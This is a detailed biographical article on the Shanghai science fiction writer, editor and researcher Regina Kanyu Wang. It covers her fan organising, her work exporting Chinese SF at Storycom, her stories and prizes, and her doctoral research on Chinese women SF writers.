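# Regina Kanyu Wang: Science Fiction Writer, Editor and Researcher

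## Education, Shanghai fandom and work in the science fiction industry

Regina Kanyu Wang (王侃瑜), born in 1990, is a science fiction (SF) writer, editor and researcher from Shanghai. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oslo, where she studies artificial intelligence from a humanities perspective, as she told the journal editor Veronica Hollinger in a November 2026 University of California Press interview, *Imagining Feminist Futures in Chinese Science Fiction*. Before becoming an academic, she organised SF fans in Shanghai and then worked selling Chinese SF abroad.

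### From a minority hobby to an export

When Wang entered university in 2008, Chinese SF (SF written in Chinese or by Chinese writers) had few readers and almost no standing with critics. At a conference in 2010, the young writer Fei Dao compared the genre to a lonely hidden army, waiting on a moor that hardly anyone watched, and said it might die there. The scholar Song Mingwei recounts the speech in *再現「不可見」之物* (2016), an essay on how Chinese SF represents the "invisible". In March 2013, *Chinese Whispers*, on the blog Schoolgirl Milky Crisis, still put the readership in the tens of thousands.

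Much of the change came through Liu Cixin's trilogy *The Three-Body Problem*, about an alien invasion. It spread through word of mouth and recommendations from well-known business figures after its last volume appeared in late 2010. Publishers responded with more SF, and by 2018 they were releasing 382 book-length works a year, nearly five times the number in 2011, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chinese sci-fi takes a giant leap towards global prominence* (2019). In *Why Is Chinese Sci-Fi Everywhere Now?*, Alter (2019) reported for the *New York Times* that a Chinese export company approached the American writer Ken Liu in autumn 2012 about translating the first volume into English. That translation won the 2015 Hugo Award for Best Novel, one of the genre's main prizes, voted on by members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon). In 2016 a second Chinese work, Hao Jingfang's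 "Folding Beijing", won a Hugo. That September Li Yuanchao, then China's vice president, spoke at a national SF convention. Wang (2020) suggests in *Chinese Science Fiction Goes Global* that this may have been the first public endorsement of the genre by such a senior official.

Wang's essay puts the output of China's SF industry at 14 billion yuan in 2017 and 45.6 billion in 2018. The two totals do not seem to cover the same things, so the industry may not have tripled in a year. Film (13 billion) and books (6.9 per cent) account for the whole 2017 figure, while the 2018 figure also includes 19.5 billion yuan from games. Film and books alone grew from about 14 billion to about 22.7 billion. Wu, Yao and Chu, in *Chinese Science Fiction in the Global Context*, give the larger total as 45.635 billion and date it to 2019, citing the 2020 edition of an industry report. Wang quotes the 2019 edition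 elsewhere in her essay, so 2018 is more likely to be the right year. Wang went into books and magazines, and books made up only 3.9 per cent of the larger total.

Fandom, the organised community of readers who run clubs, conventions and amateur magazines (fanzines), was active well before there was money in Chinese science fiction. In a history of Chinese fandom for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, the fanzine editor RiverFlow argues that fanzines provided an outlet where no professional one existed, and that many of their contributors later became researchers and publishers in the field. Exports of Chinese science fiction also began informally. The writer Chen Qiufan found Ken Liu online, offered to help get Liu's stories translated into Chinese, and sent him one of his own. Liu retranslated it, and "The Fish of Lijiang" appeared in the American online magazine *Clarkesworld* in August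 2011. *Accelerated History* (Harrison, 2021) starts its survey of the decade's short fiction from that date.

How much credit fans deserve, relative to companies and the state, is disputed. Liu told Isaacson (2021), in *Sino-American SF*, that government and commercial promotion had "largely not been all that impactful", and that only the fans' efforts interested him. Wang, writing while employed by a company, agrees that fans started it but calls government support and commercialisation critical to what followed. *Clarkesworld*'s own history partly supports both views. Two writers made the first contact without pay, and a company then helped pay for about fifty more stories.

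The World Chinese Science Fiction Association (WCSFA) has given the Xingyun Awards for Global Chinese SF since 2010. They are often called the "Chinese Nebula" but are unconnected with the American Nebula Awards. File 770's *Liu Cixin Wins a Chinese Nebula Award* notes that they are open to Chinese-language work regardless of where it was published. The older Galaxy Award took only work published by the magazine *Science Fiction World*. Wang's *Report on Chinese Nebula 2014*, written for the American site Amazing Stories, explains the procedure. WCSFA members nominate, anyone may vote on the shortlist, and a jury decides the final shortlist and the winners. The jury changes every year, and all its members except the chair stay anonymous until the ceremony. Each category usually has five finalists, and all those who don't win gold receive a silver, so a silver shows only that a finalist was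 shortlisted. Wang has many silvers, including one for Best Fan in 2014. The founders paid for the early ceremonies themselves. By 2015, File 770 reported, more than 40,000 readers were voting. The site's list of the 15th awards, *Xingyun Nebula Awards for Global Chinese Science Fiction*, records a ceremony in Chengdu in May 2024.

### Fudan and SF AppleCore

Wang took two degrees at Fudan University in Shanghai, a Bachelor of Management Sciences in business administration (2008–2012) and a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing (2012–2014), according to her CV on the University of Oslo's website, an undated page whose newest entry is from 2023. In an autobiographical essay, *于科幻中生长* (2025) ("Growing up in science fiction"), she says that she chose business because it was a popular course with good prospects, that she had never entered a writing competition, and that SF was one of several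 hobbies. At Fudan she joined the SF club, where other members introduced her to *The Three-Body Problem* and to Dan Simmons's *Hyperion*. She thought *Hyperion* was the furthest an arts student could go in the genre.

She gave the *Shanghai Daily* a more dramatic account of the change of course. According to Ke's *New generation of sci-fi writers tackle imaginary worlds*, she was an intern at HSBC in the Lujiazui financial district when a voice in her mind told her that this was not her life, so she gave up the job and went back to Fudan. The 2025 essay doesn't mention the bank and says only that she got into the creative writing programme after several attempts. The two accounts are compatible, but the internship can hardly have been long, since her CV shows one degree ending and the next beginning in 2012. She wrote a novella of more than 50,000 characters, *Of Cloud and Mist*, as her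 graduation piece, having never before planned anything of that length.

By then she had been organising SF fans for about five years. Wang recalls reading online in May 2009 about a university fantasy festival in Xi'an whose guests included her favourite writers, and wondering why Shanghai should not have one. Nearly everything known about AppleCore's founding, including this account, comes from her article *The Birth and Growth of AppleCore*, which Amazing Stories published in December 2014. The Fudan club posted an advertisement and won over the SF clubs of three other universities: Shanghai Jiaotong, Tongji, and the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology. In July a popular science group called Scientific Squirrels set up a camp outside the city to watch a total solar eclipse. Clouds hid the eclipse, but Wang made useful contacts there. On 11 October the organisers met in a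 McDonald's to name their union and chose SF AppleCore (科幻苹果核) over alternatives such as the Ephemera Association.

Newspaper profiles tend to shorten this history. Ke writes that Wang established the network, but Wang also credits others in her own article. The translator Ding Zicheng had wanted a citywide union of fans for years, and the Tongji student Jing Shanyao co-founded the group and thought of the name. Students at Tongji had also held a Shanghai forum in 2007, which is why the organisers called their 2009 event the second festival. Wang chaired the 2009 festival, according to an early biography of her on the book site Margins, but she does not claim that title in her article.

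The festival ran for about a month in November and December 2009. Fudan held the opening ceremony, Jiaotong showed films, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology held a debating contest, and Tongji hosted the editor-in-chief of *Science Fiction World* and the closing ceremony. Between these events, teams from the four universities played a live-action role-playing game across one another's campuses. In the game's story, the writers were about to destroy Shanghai and the fans had to save it. Visiting writers and editors formed one of the teams in the first round. The students did not know that such games already existed elsewhere, and Wang says they "managed to reinvent" the form.

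AppleCore repeated the festival every year from 2011 to 2014. In October 2013 it added a free monthly gathering, mainly for fans who had graduated and were working in the city. Wang took the idea from the pub meetings of Finnish fans, but going to pubs is not a common custom in China, so the Shanghai version became an afternoon lecture, film or panel followed by dinner. AppleCore started a reading group in November 2014, beginning with Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity*. It also helped the Shanghai Science & Technology Association run more formal events to popularise science.

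Wang called AppleCore the largest fan group in Eastern China in the full title of the 2014 article and again, nearly twelve years later, in the interview with the University of California Press. The fan wiki Fancyclopedia makes the same claim, but the reading list under its entry opens with an essay by Wang, so it is hardly an independent source. Neither source gives a membership figure for AppleCore or any rival, so the claim may well be true, but it rests on Wang's word.

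Between October 2014 and March 2017 she also wrote thirteen pieces in English on Chinese SF for Amazing Stories, which introduced her as its first Chinese contributor. At the 2014 Xingyun weekend in Beijing she looked after two tables. One was for AppleCore, whose smog masks, printed with its logo, sold badly. The other was for Helsinki's bid to host the 2017 Worldcon, and it sold no memberships. She was the bid's agent in China and had carried its promotional material from Dublin to Shanghai by way of London, Helsinki and Moscow.

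Her paid job in those years was at the Nordic Centre at Fudan, a joint venture between the university and a group of Nordic universities. Her CV lists her as Program Officer there from 2014 to 2016. She does not mention the post in her published recollections.

### Storycom and the selling of stories abroad

In 2016 Wang joined Storycom, a Chinese company that develops SF for film and sells it to foreign publishers. Her CV lists her as Overseas Market Director until 2020. The Margins biography gives her title as "International PR Manager", perhaps an earlier title for much the same work.

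*Clarkesworld* was the company's best-known partner, and the partnership began before she worked there. After "The Fish of Lijiang", the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, had published a few more translations. He didn't know they had attracted attention in China until Storycom emailed him. Clarke announced an agreement in September 2014, and Paper Republic's *Chinese science fiction to be a feature of Clarkesworld* reproduces the announcement. A panel that included Liu Cixin and Ken Liu would recommend stories already published in Chinese, and Clarke would choose one for every issue. Readers contributed through a Kickstarter campaign.

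Translation was hard to fund because American publishers were often unwilling to pay for it, Wang explains, and Chinese government funds did not treat SF as a priority. In the early days, author and translator split whatever the story earned, so the translator had no guaranteed fee. Storycom instead paid for the translation itself. *Clarkesworld* then paid only its standard fee to the Chinese author, so a translated story cost the magazine no more than one written in English. Wang credits the steady work with creating a pool of translators who could eventually ask for better terms, and some American publishers began to pay them directly. After five years, the magazine had published nearly fifty Chinese stories. The translator Dudak, in *My Translation Work*, lists Storycom beside stories in issues 177 and 183, both from 2021, so the arrangement seems to have continued after Wang left the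 company.

Chinese science fiction was translated into English first for a commercial reason. Wang told Isaacson in May 2020 that foreign magazines and publishers needed stories, "led by the 'diversity' needs of the US market", and that other languages followed. Isaacson reports that almost all of the some fifteen translations of *The Three-Body Problem* came after the English one, and that the Italian translator worked from the English text. Wang also quoted a Chinese trade saying, 出口转内销, "exportation turns into domestic sales", meaning that a foreign edition or prize draws Chinese readers to a book. In the same article, Ken Liu finds this dependence on outside approval troubling, and Isaacson adds that translators sometimes adjusted stories to American views on gender and that some of these changes were carried back into the Chinese editions.

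By 2020 Storycom also had partners in Italy (Future Fiction), Germany (*Kapsel*) and Romania (*Galaxy 42*). It looked for more at conventions. For the 2017 Worldcon in Helsinki, Wang and Storycom's chief executive, Zhang Yiwen, edited a 51-page English booklet. The Big Sky Library's *Chinese Science Fiction* lists its contents. The booklet prints the first paragraph of fifteen stories already available in English, each with a code that readers could scan to find the rest online. Nine others, not yet translated, appear only as summaries, including Wang's "The Firefighter". There are also essays on the year in Chinese SF, Chinese SF studies and Storycom itself. The booklet had no cover price and would have worked much like a sales catalogue for editors.

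The best-documented deal of Wang's time at Storycom came at the end of it. On 27 October 2020 the American publisher Tordotcom announced that it had bought world English rights to *The Way Spring Arrives and Other Stories*, an anthology by women and nonbinary writers, from Wang, Zhang and Emily Xueni Jin at Storycom. Tor.com's *Announcing The Way Spring Arrives and Other Stories* (2020) lists Wang as editor and co-producer. Along with permission to translate, Storycom offered a package of fifteen named authors, eleven translators and four essayists, so the publisher did not have to find a translator or judge a Chinese text unaided. According to the announcement, Wang would soon join a research project at Oslo. Pan Macmillan's author page repeats the announcement's biography of her almost word for word, so it still lists her at Storycom.

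Chinese SF still does not have a large presence in English. In April 2026, China Daily reported that Cheetham, managing director of the British publisher Head of Zeus, believed only a small fraction of translated fiction reaches English readers because it costs more, and that very little of that fraction is Chinese SF.

### Offices in associations

The University of Oslo CV is the only source for most of her offices, so they were current in or around 2023 and may have lapsed since. It lists her as a board member of the Plurality University Network, a founding member of the Asia SF Association, a regular member of the Shanghai Writers Association and its contract writer for 2019, and a member of the science fiction committee of the Shanghai Popular Science Writers' Association. It also lists her as vice chair of the WCSFA, whereas Fancyclopedia's *Regina Kanyu Wang* and the Margins biography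 both call her a council member. The most likely explanation is that she was promoted, since Margins mentions nothing later than 2016, but neither page dates her council membership.

The WCSFA post matters more than the others because the association gives the Xingyun Awards, which Wang has won several times. When she described the rules in 2014, she said serving jurors could not be nominated but mentioned no such bar for the association's officers. A June 2025 biography from the Berlin arts centre HKW omits all of these offices and describes her as a writer, researcher and editor who lives and works between Shanghai and Oslo.

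## Fiction, translation, editing and awards

Wang told the American magazine Lightspeed that she had wanted to research SF for her master's degree but ended up in creative writing, where she had to write stories and wrote the kind she liked to read. She first published fiction in 2015, the year her short story "Back to Myan" won SF Comet, an international competition. "Of Cloud and Mist", the novella she had written to graduate, also appeared that year.

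### Stories and collections

"Back to Myan" came out in English in October 2017, in *Where the Stars Rise*, Laksa Media's anthology of Asian science fiction and fantasy. Hu Shaoyan translated it, according to *Short Fiction*, Fonda Lee's list of her own work, which includes the anthology. An Italian edition of "Of Cloud and Mist" followed in 2019. "The Brain Box" (2018) appeared in English in *Broken Stars* (2019), which Ken Liu edited and translated, and in Japanese, German, Russian and Spanish in 2020. *Broken Stars* had both an American and a British publisher, according to *The Brain Box*, an entry in Author Wars' online bibliography. By June 2025, HKW was crediting Wang with stories in more than ten languages.

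Her job at Storycom probably helped her get published abroad. In 2019 and 2020, while she worked there, her stories appeared in Italian, German and Romanian, and the company had partners in all three countries. Storycom was also helping to pay for the Chinese stories in *Clarkesworld*, which published "The Language Sheath" in May 2020. Her stories may well have merited publication, but the number of languages they appeared in is a poor measure of how much foreign editors wanted them.

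Wang has published two collections in Chinese, *Of Cloud and Mist 2.2* and *The Seafood Restaurant*. Both were out, or at least announced, by about October 2020, because the biography that heads Los Angeles Public Library's *Interview With an Author* lists them. That biography must date from around then, since it describes her as still at Storycom and about to join the Oslo project. Drachenhaus Verlag published *The Seafood Restaurant* in German in 2024, and she presented it at the Frankfurt Book Fair on 19 October, according to Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Beyond the Future* (2024). She also had a German edition of "Zhurong on Mars", her story about an AI on Mars, to present there. It was published by MaroVerlag and Kapsel, the magazine that had been Storycom's German partner.

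The title story of *The Seafood Restaurant* begins like non-fiction and slowly turns into horror. Its protagonist runs far from home and ends up in a remote New England town frighteningly like the place she left. DAI Heidelberg's announcement of a reading, *The Seafood Restaurant*, describes the story as a tale of otherness in a world where everyone wants to be the same.

Wang used the idea of escape again in *The Winter Garden*, which *Clarkesworld* published in Emily Jin's translation in September 2021. Its heroine lets other people and circumstances make her decisions, then tries out an alternate universe in which she seems to have a better life. Naik reviewed the story favourably, but thought the heroine avoids choosing so often that it would have been repetitive if Wang had handled it less skilfully.

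The same story may be published in Japanese. In a June 2026 pamphlet for its Contemporary Literature Gallery, the Tokyo publisher Shueisha (2026) summarises a story about a secretary in a quantum physics department who is about to lose her job, learns how to teleport to parallel worlds and jumps to Dublin in winter. The layout does not make it entirely clear which author the summary belongs to, but Wang is on the list and the plot fits. The other Chinese authors listed include Lu Xun, Yan Lianke and Can Xue, none of them known for science fiction. Wang already had some recognition in literary circles. "The Language Sheath" first appeared in *Harvest*, a literary bimonthly, and won an annual short story award for 2019 from the Shanghai Writers' Association.

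In *A Record of Lost Time*, published in Lightspeed in November 2023, a device called the FastForward lets people think and move faster. It sits behind the ear and injects T-42, a substance from meteorites. One dose triples the user's speed for about half an hour. The company limits monthly doses, officially to prevent addiction. An unnamed writer collects testimony from four people who gave up the device or never wanted it.

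Mo Xin, a beauty streamer, promotes the FastForward to an audience of fifty million. She recognises every trick in its marketing, since a dose runs out like a face cream and the customer has to come back for more. She stops when her partner notices her wrinkles. Yan Dongdong, a percussionist, has never used the device, but her conductor tells her she is dragging the beat. At home she sets a metronome to 120 beats a minute and hears closer to 180, because the metronome has sped up along with everything around it.

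Wei Wei, a corporate responsibility consultant, gives the reason. FastForward hires her after a user dies giving birth at twenty-three weeks to a baby as developed as one born at forty-three. T-42 gives off "time radiation", which speeds up ageing in nearby people and things, and the company has known this for years. By then it has six hundred million users. Cen Xiao, an ecotourism guide, has watched poachers use the device to catch birds and wardens use it to catch poachers. Eventually the animals speed up too. On a school outing, Cen meets a girl from a poor village who can't stand how much her city classmates fidget.

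Wang compared the product to fossil fuel, which people keep burning although they know the harm it does. The plot follows this comparison closely, with users benefiting at once while the damage spreads to everyone, including those who refuse. The unnamed writer has no good option, since staying slow does nothing to slow the world and joining in brings the end nearer. Wang told the magazine that she is probably this character, who keeps a record without being sure that writing is of any use. T-42 is closer to a magic potion than to a scientific idea. The story is most inventive about how a company would sell such a product and then manage the scandal, and Wang's business degree seems to have helped with this.

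Her most recent fiction includes "The Island and The Human", which won a prize in March 2025, and a story for *Body, Again*, an anthology of new stories about the body by six women. Kim Choyeop, Cheon Seonran and Kim Cheonggyul are from Korea, and Cheng Jingbo, Zhouwen and Wang are from China. The book came out first in Korea and then, in August 2025, in China. Wang posted on Bluesky that it was the best-selling title of its Chinese publisher, Shanghai Translation Publishing House, during the Shanghai book fair.

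### Working in two languages

Biographies of Wang usually say that she writes fiction, non-fiction and academic essays in both Chinese and English. She wrote her best-known fiction in Chinese, and others translated it into English. Her translators include Ken Liu, Emily Jin, Hu Shaoyan, Rebecca F. Kuang and S. Qiouyi Lu, who translated "Zhurong on Mars". She wrote her reports for Amazing Stories directly in English.

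Wang and Jin together translated *The Language Sheath* (2020), a story about translation in which a linguist helps a technology company build a machine that corrects how people speak. Yen Ooi, a writer and researcher who grew up in Malaysia with four first languages, wondered how someone living in Shanghai could understand so well what emigrant families go through over language. Ooi (2021), *Language and the Borders of Identity in "The Language Sheath"*, attributes this understanding to Wang's mother tongue being Shanghainese rather than Mandarin, the national language. Ooi reads the story as being about colonisation through language, which can happen within a country as well as between countries. On that account, Wang was already working in a second language when she wrote in standard Chinese. In August 2024, Wang joined a panel at the Glasgow Worldcon on inventing worlds in English as a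 second language.

Wang is careful to credit her translators. In the Lightspeed interview, she called Kuang "equally important" to the text readers had in front of them. The title is an example of Kuang's contribution. The Chinese title, 陨时, literally means the fall or collapse of time and sounds exactly like the word for meteorite, so it refers to both the story's theme and the source of T-42. The pun doesn't work in English, so Kuang came up with "A Record of Lost Time", which Wang said she loved just as much.

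Wang has also translated into Chinese, as one of ten translators of Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Found and the Lost*. The book contains thirteen novellas, so she probably translated one or two of them. Le Guin is one of the five writers Wang names as her main influences, as is Chen Qiufan, who also worked on the translation. The other translators included Hu Shaoyan, who had translated "Back to Myan", and the writer Mu Ming, whose work Wang was publishing in English at about the same time. All ten translators shared a silver Xingyun for the book in 2023.

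### Anthologies and magazine issues

Wang's two English anthologies both came out in 2022, and each has a simple rule for choosing contributors. *The Way Spring Arrives and Other Stories*, which she edited with Yu Chen, includes only women and nonbinary writers. NYU Shanghai's *Award-Winning Author Regina Wang Probes the Future of China's Sci-Fi* reports arguments relevant to that choice from her online talk in February 2022. She argued that Chinese SF still carries the masculine legacy of the Western books translated into Chinese, and that women have too few places in its fan and writers' organisations. Many women who write Chinese SF say they have never been treated unequally. Both can be true, since a writer may be treated fairly by every editor she deals with in a field where men still hold most of the official posts.

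She also had a literary reason for mixing science fiction with fantasy in the book. The title story, by Wang Nuonuo, uses the language of popular science to retell Chinese myths about immortals who made the world. Regina Kanyu Wang praised it as an experiment in "breaking out of our current understanding of mainstream, hardcore science fiction", with room for a world that science has not yet described. She also placed essays among the stories, rather than at the front or back as many anthologies do, so that readers new to the field would get some background as they read. The hardcover has 385 pages.

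For *New Voices in Chinese Science Fiction*, Wang, Neil Clarke and the writer Xia Jia chose eight authors who had not yet appeared in English. Clarke explains on the book's Apple Books page that, after eleven years of publishing Chinese SF, he wanted to include people whom English readers did not know. Choosing newcomers addresses a weakness in the trade Wang had worked in, where foreign editors who cannot read Chinese tend to ask for authors whose work has already sold. Clarkesworld Books published the anthology, a much slimmer book at 214 pages, in July 2022. Its entry in FantLab, a Russian database, lists an introduction by Xia Jia and stories by Shuang Chimu, Xiao Liu, Yang Wanqing, Hui Hu and Mu Ming. Andy Dudak translated at least two of the stories, and Kuang translated Hui Hu's "PTSD". Wang told Lightspeed that she was very proud of both anthologies.

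Her magazine work is more about discussing Chinese SF than publishing stories. She and Ooi guest-edited *Chinese SF*, the spring 2021 issue of Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's critical journal. The two have worked together several times, which is relevant to Ooi's admiring article on "The Language Sheath", published a month before that issue.

In December 2022, the fanzine Journey Planet published a bilingual issue, *Chinese Science Fiction & Space*, which Wang co-edited. Its table of contents lists each piece's original language and translator. Kin-Ming Looi wrote in English about following Chinese SF from the diaspora, and Jiang Qingying translated the essay into Chinese. Other pieces discuss space and the female body in Ling Chen's fiction, and the search for forgotten SF from China's Republican era. Wang interviewed two artists, Feifei Ruan in English and Sharksden in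 Chinese. RiverFlow, the historian of Chinese fanzines, translated the Ruan interview.

She also co-edited the English version of *The Making of The Wandering Earth: A Film Production Handbook*, about the 2019 film based on a Liu Cixin story, according to a biography from the American writers' association SFWA. Lightspeed's biography of her gives the title as "The Routledge Handbook of The Wandering Earth", which appears to be a mistake.

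### Prizes

The University of Oslo page lists her prizes up to 2023. The later entries in the table come from her own announcements.

| Year | Prize and category | Work | Result | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Xingyun, Best Fan | – | Silver | – |
| 2015 | Xingyun, Best Movie Script | "Of Cloud and Mist" | Gold | Anna Wu |
| 2015 | Xingyun, Best New Writer | – | Silver | – |
| 2015 | Xingyun, Best Fan | – | Silver | – |
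| 2015 | SF Comet | "Back to Myan" | Winner | – |
| 2016 | Xingyun, Best Novella | "Of Cloud and Mist" | Silver | – |
| 2016 | Xingyun, Best New Writer | – | Silver | – |
| 2016 | Xingyun, Best Work for Potential Movie Adaptation | "Mechanical Squirrel" | Shortlisted | – |
| 2019 | Shanghai Writers' Association, annual short story award | "The Language Sheath" | Winner | – |
| 2022 | Xingyun, Best Review | Essay on the *Sunlight Trilogy* | Silver | – |
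| 2022 | Xingyun, Best Non-fiction | Report on a "Sci-Fi China" workshop | Silver | – |
| 2023 | Xingyun, Best Short Story | "A Record of Lost Time" | Silver | – |
| 2023 | Xingyun, Best Translation | *The Found and the Lost* | Silver | Nine co-translators |
| 2023 | Hugo, Best Short Story | "Zhurong on Mars" | Finalist | – |
| 2023 | Hugo, Best Fanzine | Journey Planet | Finalist | Fourteen co-editors |
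| 2023 | Locus, Best Anthology | *The Way Spring Arrives* | Finalist | Yu Chen |
| 2024 | Hugo, Best Fanzine | Journey Planet | Finalist | Co-editors |
| 2025 | SF Planet, Best SF Short Story | "The Island and The Human" | Winner | – |
| 2025 | Future Writer Award | – | First prize | – |

Biographies disagree about how many Xingyun Awards she has won. NYU Shanghai called her a five-time winner in early 2022, and Frankfurter Buchmesse put the figure at nine in October 2024, partly because she won four more silvers in 2022 and 2023. But Oslo's list has six golds and silvers up to 2016 and ten up to 2023, so both biographies are one short. Whoever counted may have treated one of the repeated prizes, Best Fan or Best New Writer, as a single award. They may also have counted only the silvers, which number five and nine, although it would be strange to leave out the gold.

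The larger problem is the word "won", because nine of the ten awards are silvers. She was a finalist in those categories but did not take the gold. By the standard of the Hugos, where only first place counts as a win, she had won one Xingyun by 2023, for a film script written with Anna Wu. Her silvers are unusually varied, covering fan work, fiction, criticism, non-fiction and translation.

"Zhurong on Mars" became a Hugo finalist before its English translation was published. Wang was still expecting the translation in November 2023, after the vote, so most of the nominations probably came from people who had read the story in Chinese. The 2023 Worldcon was held in Chengdu, and many more Chinese fans than usual could take part. The ballot became controversial in January 2024, when the published voting figures showed that administrators had excluded several works with enough nominations, including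 Kuang's novel *Babel*, without giving a reason. Journey Planet was a finalist again in 2024, which accounts for the three Hugo nominations in the Frankfurt biography.

Wang announced the SF Planet Award on 30 March 2025, and HKW's June 2025 biography of her also mentions it. The only source for the Future Writer Award is Wang herself. In a post of 6 June 2025, she thanked East China Normal University and the judges for the first prize and said that the writer Qiu Huadong and the publisher Huang Yuhai had handed her the trophy.

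## Doctoral research on Chinese women science fiction writers

Wang left Storycom in 2020 and began a doctorate at the University of Oslo on women who write Chinese science fiction, including some whose work she had been selling abroad.

### CoFUTURES and the degree

In Oslo she joined CoFUTURES, a research group on science fiction and ideas of the future worldwide. Bodhisattva Chattopadhyay, a scholar of literature and science, leads the group. Wang worked on the project "CoFutures: Pathways to Possible Presents", of which Chattopadhyay is principal investigator, according to a University of Oslo profile. The European Union funded the project through a European Research Council Starting Grant (Horizon 2020 agreement 852190).

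The original plan, listed on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, covered five traditions of writing about the future: African and African diaspora, Chinese, Arab and Gulf, Latin American, and Indian. Chattopadhyay's starting point was that these writers all respond to the same global changes but imagine local ways of living with them, and that nobody had a method for studying them together. The plan listed changes in population, climate and technology, and population later became part of Wang's best-known idea.

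Wang worked on the Chinese part of the project as a research fellow in the Department of Culture Studies and Oriental Languages. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science said her project was about women writers in Chinese SF. She also wrote an article on mobility and immobility in the film *The Wandering Earth*, which CORDIS lists among the *CoFutures* publications in Chinese and English versions. In the summer of 2024, she and three colleagues spent twenty days running CoFUTURES events in Salvador, São Paulo, Bogotá and Tijuana.

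On 4 October 2024 Wang posted on Bluesky that she was "officially a doctor", so she presumably defended her thesis that day. She received her diploma, in cultural studies, at a ceremony on 28 November. Her thesis was article-based, and one of the articles, on what she calls the GRP Triangle, came out in 2025.

The EU project was ending at about the same time. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers work up to December 2024, the team had done fieldwork in a dozen countries and interviewed more than 200 people who create fiction and art about the future. The group has continued since the grant ended, and Lilleslåtten's *Envisioning a radically different future makes us more prepared* describes its growth from a project into a research organisation. In November 2025 Wang was advertising the first issue of the group's journal, *Polyfora*, which accepts stories and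 artworks as well as peer-reviewed articles.

### A history with the women put back

Wang began with *The Evolution of Nüwa*, a history of women in 120 years of Chinese SF, published in 2021 in the issue of Vector that she co-edited. The essay is organized in stages around three stories that borrow the name of Nüwa, the goddess who, in Chinese myth, mended the broken sky and created human beings. Wang argues that women appeared in Chinese SF as characters long before they appeared as authors, and that women authors then took decades to say openly that they were writing as women.

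The first of the three stories is *The Stone of Nüwa* (1904), by a writer who used the name Haitianduxiaozi. It describes a utopia of women skilled in medicine, science and martial arts who set out to save China, partly by training pretty girls to marry officials and assassinate them. Wang finds the characters exaggerated, but thinks the story is probably the earliest feminist SF in China. She found hardly any women writing original SF then or in the next seventy years. The two earliest she names are Ji Wei, who started publishing around 1978, and Zhang Jing, who started in 1985. Zhang's "The Love of Nüwa" (1991) is the second story. An alien on a field trip to ancient Earth defies her fiancé to save the local people from a flood. She can never go home, so she marries an Earth man and becomes the mother of humanity. In the third, Xiu Xinyu's "Eve and Eve" (2019), also titled "Big Nüwa Era",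 all-female aliens arrive to collect Earth's women and explain that men are a defective by-product of reproduction.

The most interesting part of the essay is about the women who refused the label. Ling Chen and Zhao Haihong, who emerged in the 1990s, both insisted that their writing was androgynous, although both wrote about marriage, childbearing and careers. Ling Chen was pleased when readers took her for a man. Wang blames the book trade for this reluctance. After the 1995 United Nations women's conference in Beijing, publishers marketed women's writing about desire as "beauty writing" and later "body writing", and many serious authors did not want to be associated with it. Wang says the more recent openness "may be linked" to the #MeToo movement. Her best example is the writer Gu Shi, who said in 2016 that an author's sex made no difference in SF but by 2020 saw her own habit of using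 male narrators as a problem.

Wang is part of the history she writes about. She cites "The Language Sheath" as evidence of her own feminist awakening, lists the forthcoming *The Way Spring Arrives* among the signs of progress, and praises three women who run SF companies, including Zhang Yiwen, her former chief executive at Storycom.

Two years after discussing Xia Jia in a paragraph of the Nüwa essay, Wang devoted a whole article to her. *Female SF, Porridge SF, and Sinopedia* (Wang, 2023), a peer-reviewed article in the *Journal of the Fantastic in the Arts*, uses her work to discuss the genres of contemporary Chinese SF. "Porridge SF" is Xia Jia's joking term for a mixture of SF, fantasy and fairy tale that is even softer than soft SF, which has little hard science in it. *Sinopedia* is a series of her stories set in a near-future China, where small gadgets help ordinary people cope with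 old age or mental illness. Every story has the same protagonist, a woman who is a humanities scholar. In a 2008 afterword, Xia Jia had asked why SF stories could not be set in the East and why the protagonist could not be a woman. Wang had argued in the Nüwa essay that these questions exposed the genre's Western and masculine defaults. Wang and Xia Jia also edited an anthology together in 2022.

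### Yin, yang and the environment

In talks during the same years, Wang connected gender with ecology through yin and yang, the paired forces of traditional Chinese cosmology. At a conference roundtable published as *Can Chinese Science Fiction Transcend Binary Thinking?* (Ma, Chan and colleagues, 2021), she drew on the scholar Dai Jinhua, who argues that the modern Chinese idea of "woman" as a gender came from the West in the early twentieth century. Before then, yin and yang had stood for female and male, but also for dark and light or river and mountain, and each could turn into the other. Wang sees the same search for balance in two 2018 stories that are not mainly about gender, Nian Yu's "The Equilibrium Formula" and Mu Ming's "The Heart of Time". In both, two symbiotic alien species must cooperate to survive a dangerously hot world.

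At NYU Shanghai in 2022, she said more broadly that Chinese SF, "especially in women's writing", has less of the clear binary thinking found in many classics of the genre. Its writers imagine people, machines, plants and fungi combining, so that humans can win without nature losing. One of her favourite examples, which she described to the University of Oslo, is Xia Jia's "The Martian Architect". In the story, a ship reaches a settlement on Mars after a virus has killed everyone aboard except a small child. The settlers can let the child in and risk infection, or leave it to die. Instead, the heroine moves onto the ship with the child, and others gradually join them in a new society.

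The story suits her purpose, but yin and yang are a doubtful tool for escaping binaries. Mia Chen Ma, who chaired the roundtable, said people had asked her whether the pair is just another binary. She answered that Daoism treats the two as embedded in each other, with vitality circulating between them, so a person's sex does not fix what that person is. That answers the question about the philosophy but is less helpful on how critics use it. In the Oslo interview, Wang herself described yin as feminine, softer values in contrast to masculine yang, and a critic who looks for soft values in women's stories may well confirm the stereotype.

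### Three hundred stories

Wang told the University of California Press that she built her own database of over 300 stories by Chinese women for her thesis. Each entry gives the story's basic information, a plot synopsis, its key themes and its relationships to other works. She calls this distant reading, which means recording and comparing features of many texts instead of reading a few closely. Some scholars do this by having a computer count words in thousands of books. Wang's method is closer to ordinary reading, because somebody has to understand a plot to summarise it, and the themes in the entries are her own judgements.

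She also interviewed 53 people during fieldwork, including writers, scholars, editors, artists and entrepreneurs, and used industry data. The database can show which subjects recur, the industry data describe the market the stories were written for, and in interviews writers can explain why they chose their subjects.

### The GRP Triangle

After sorting the stories, Wang drew the pattern she saw as a triangle, with growth, resource and population at its corners. In economic terms, each of the three limits the others. An economy needs materials and workers to grow. A larger population provides more workers but also needs more food, land and energy. A government that cuts births to spare its resources will be short of workers a generation later.

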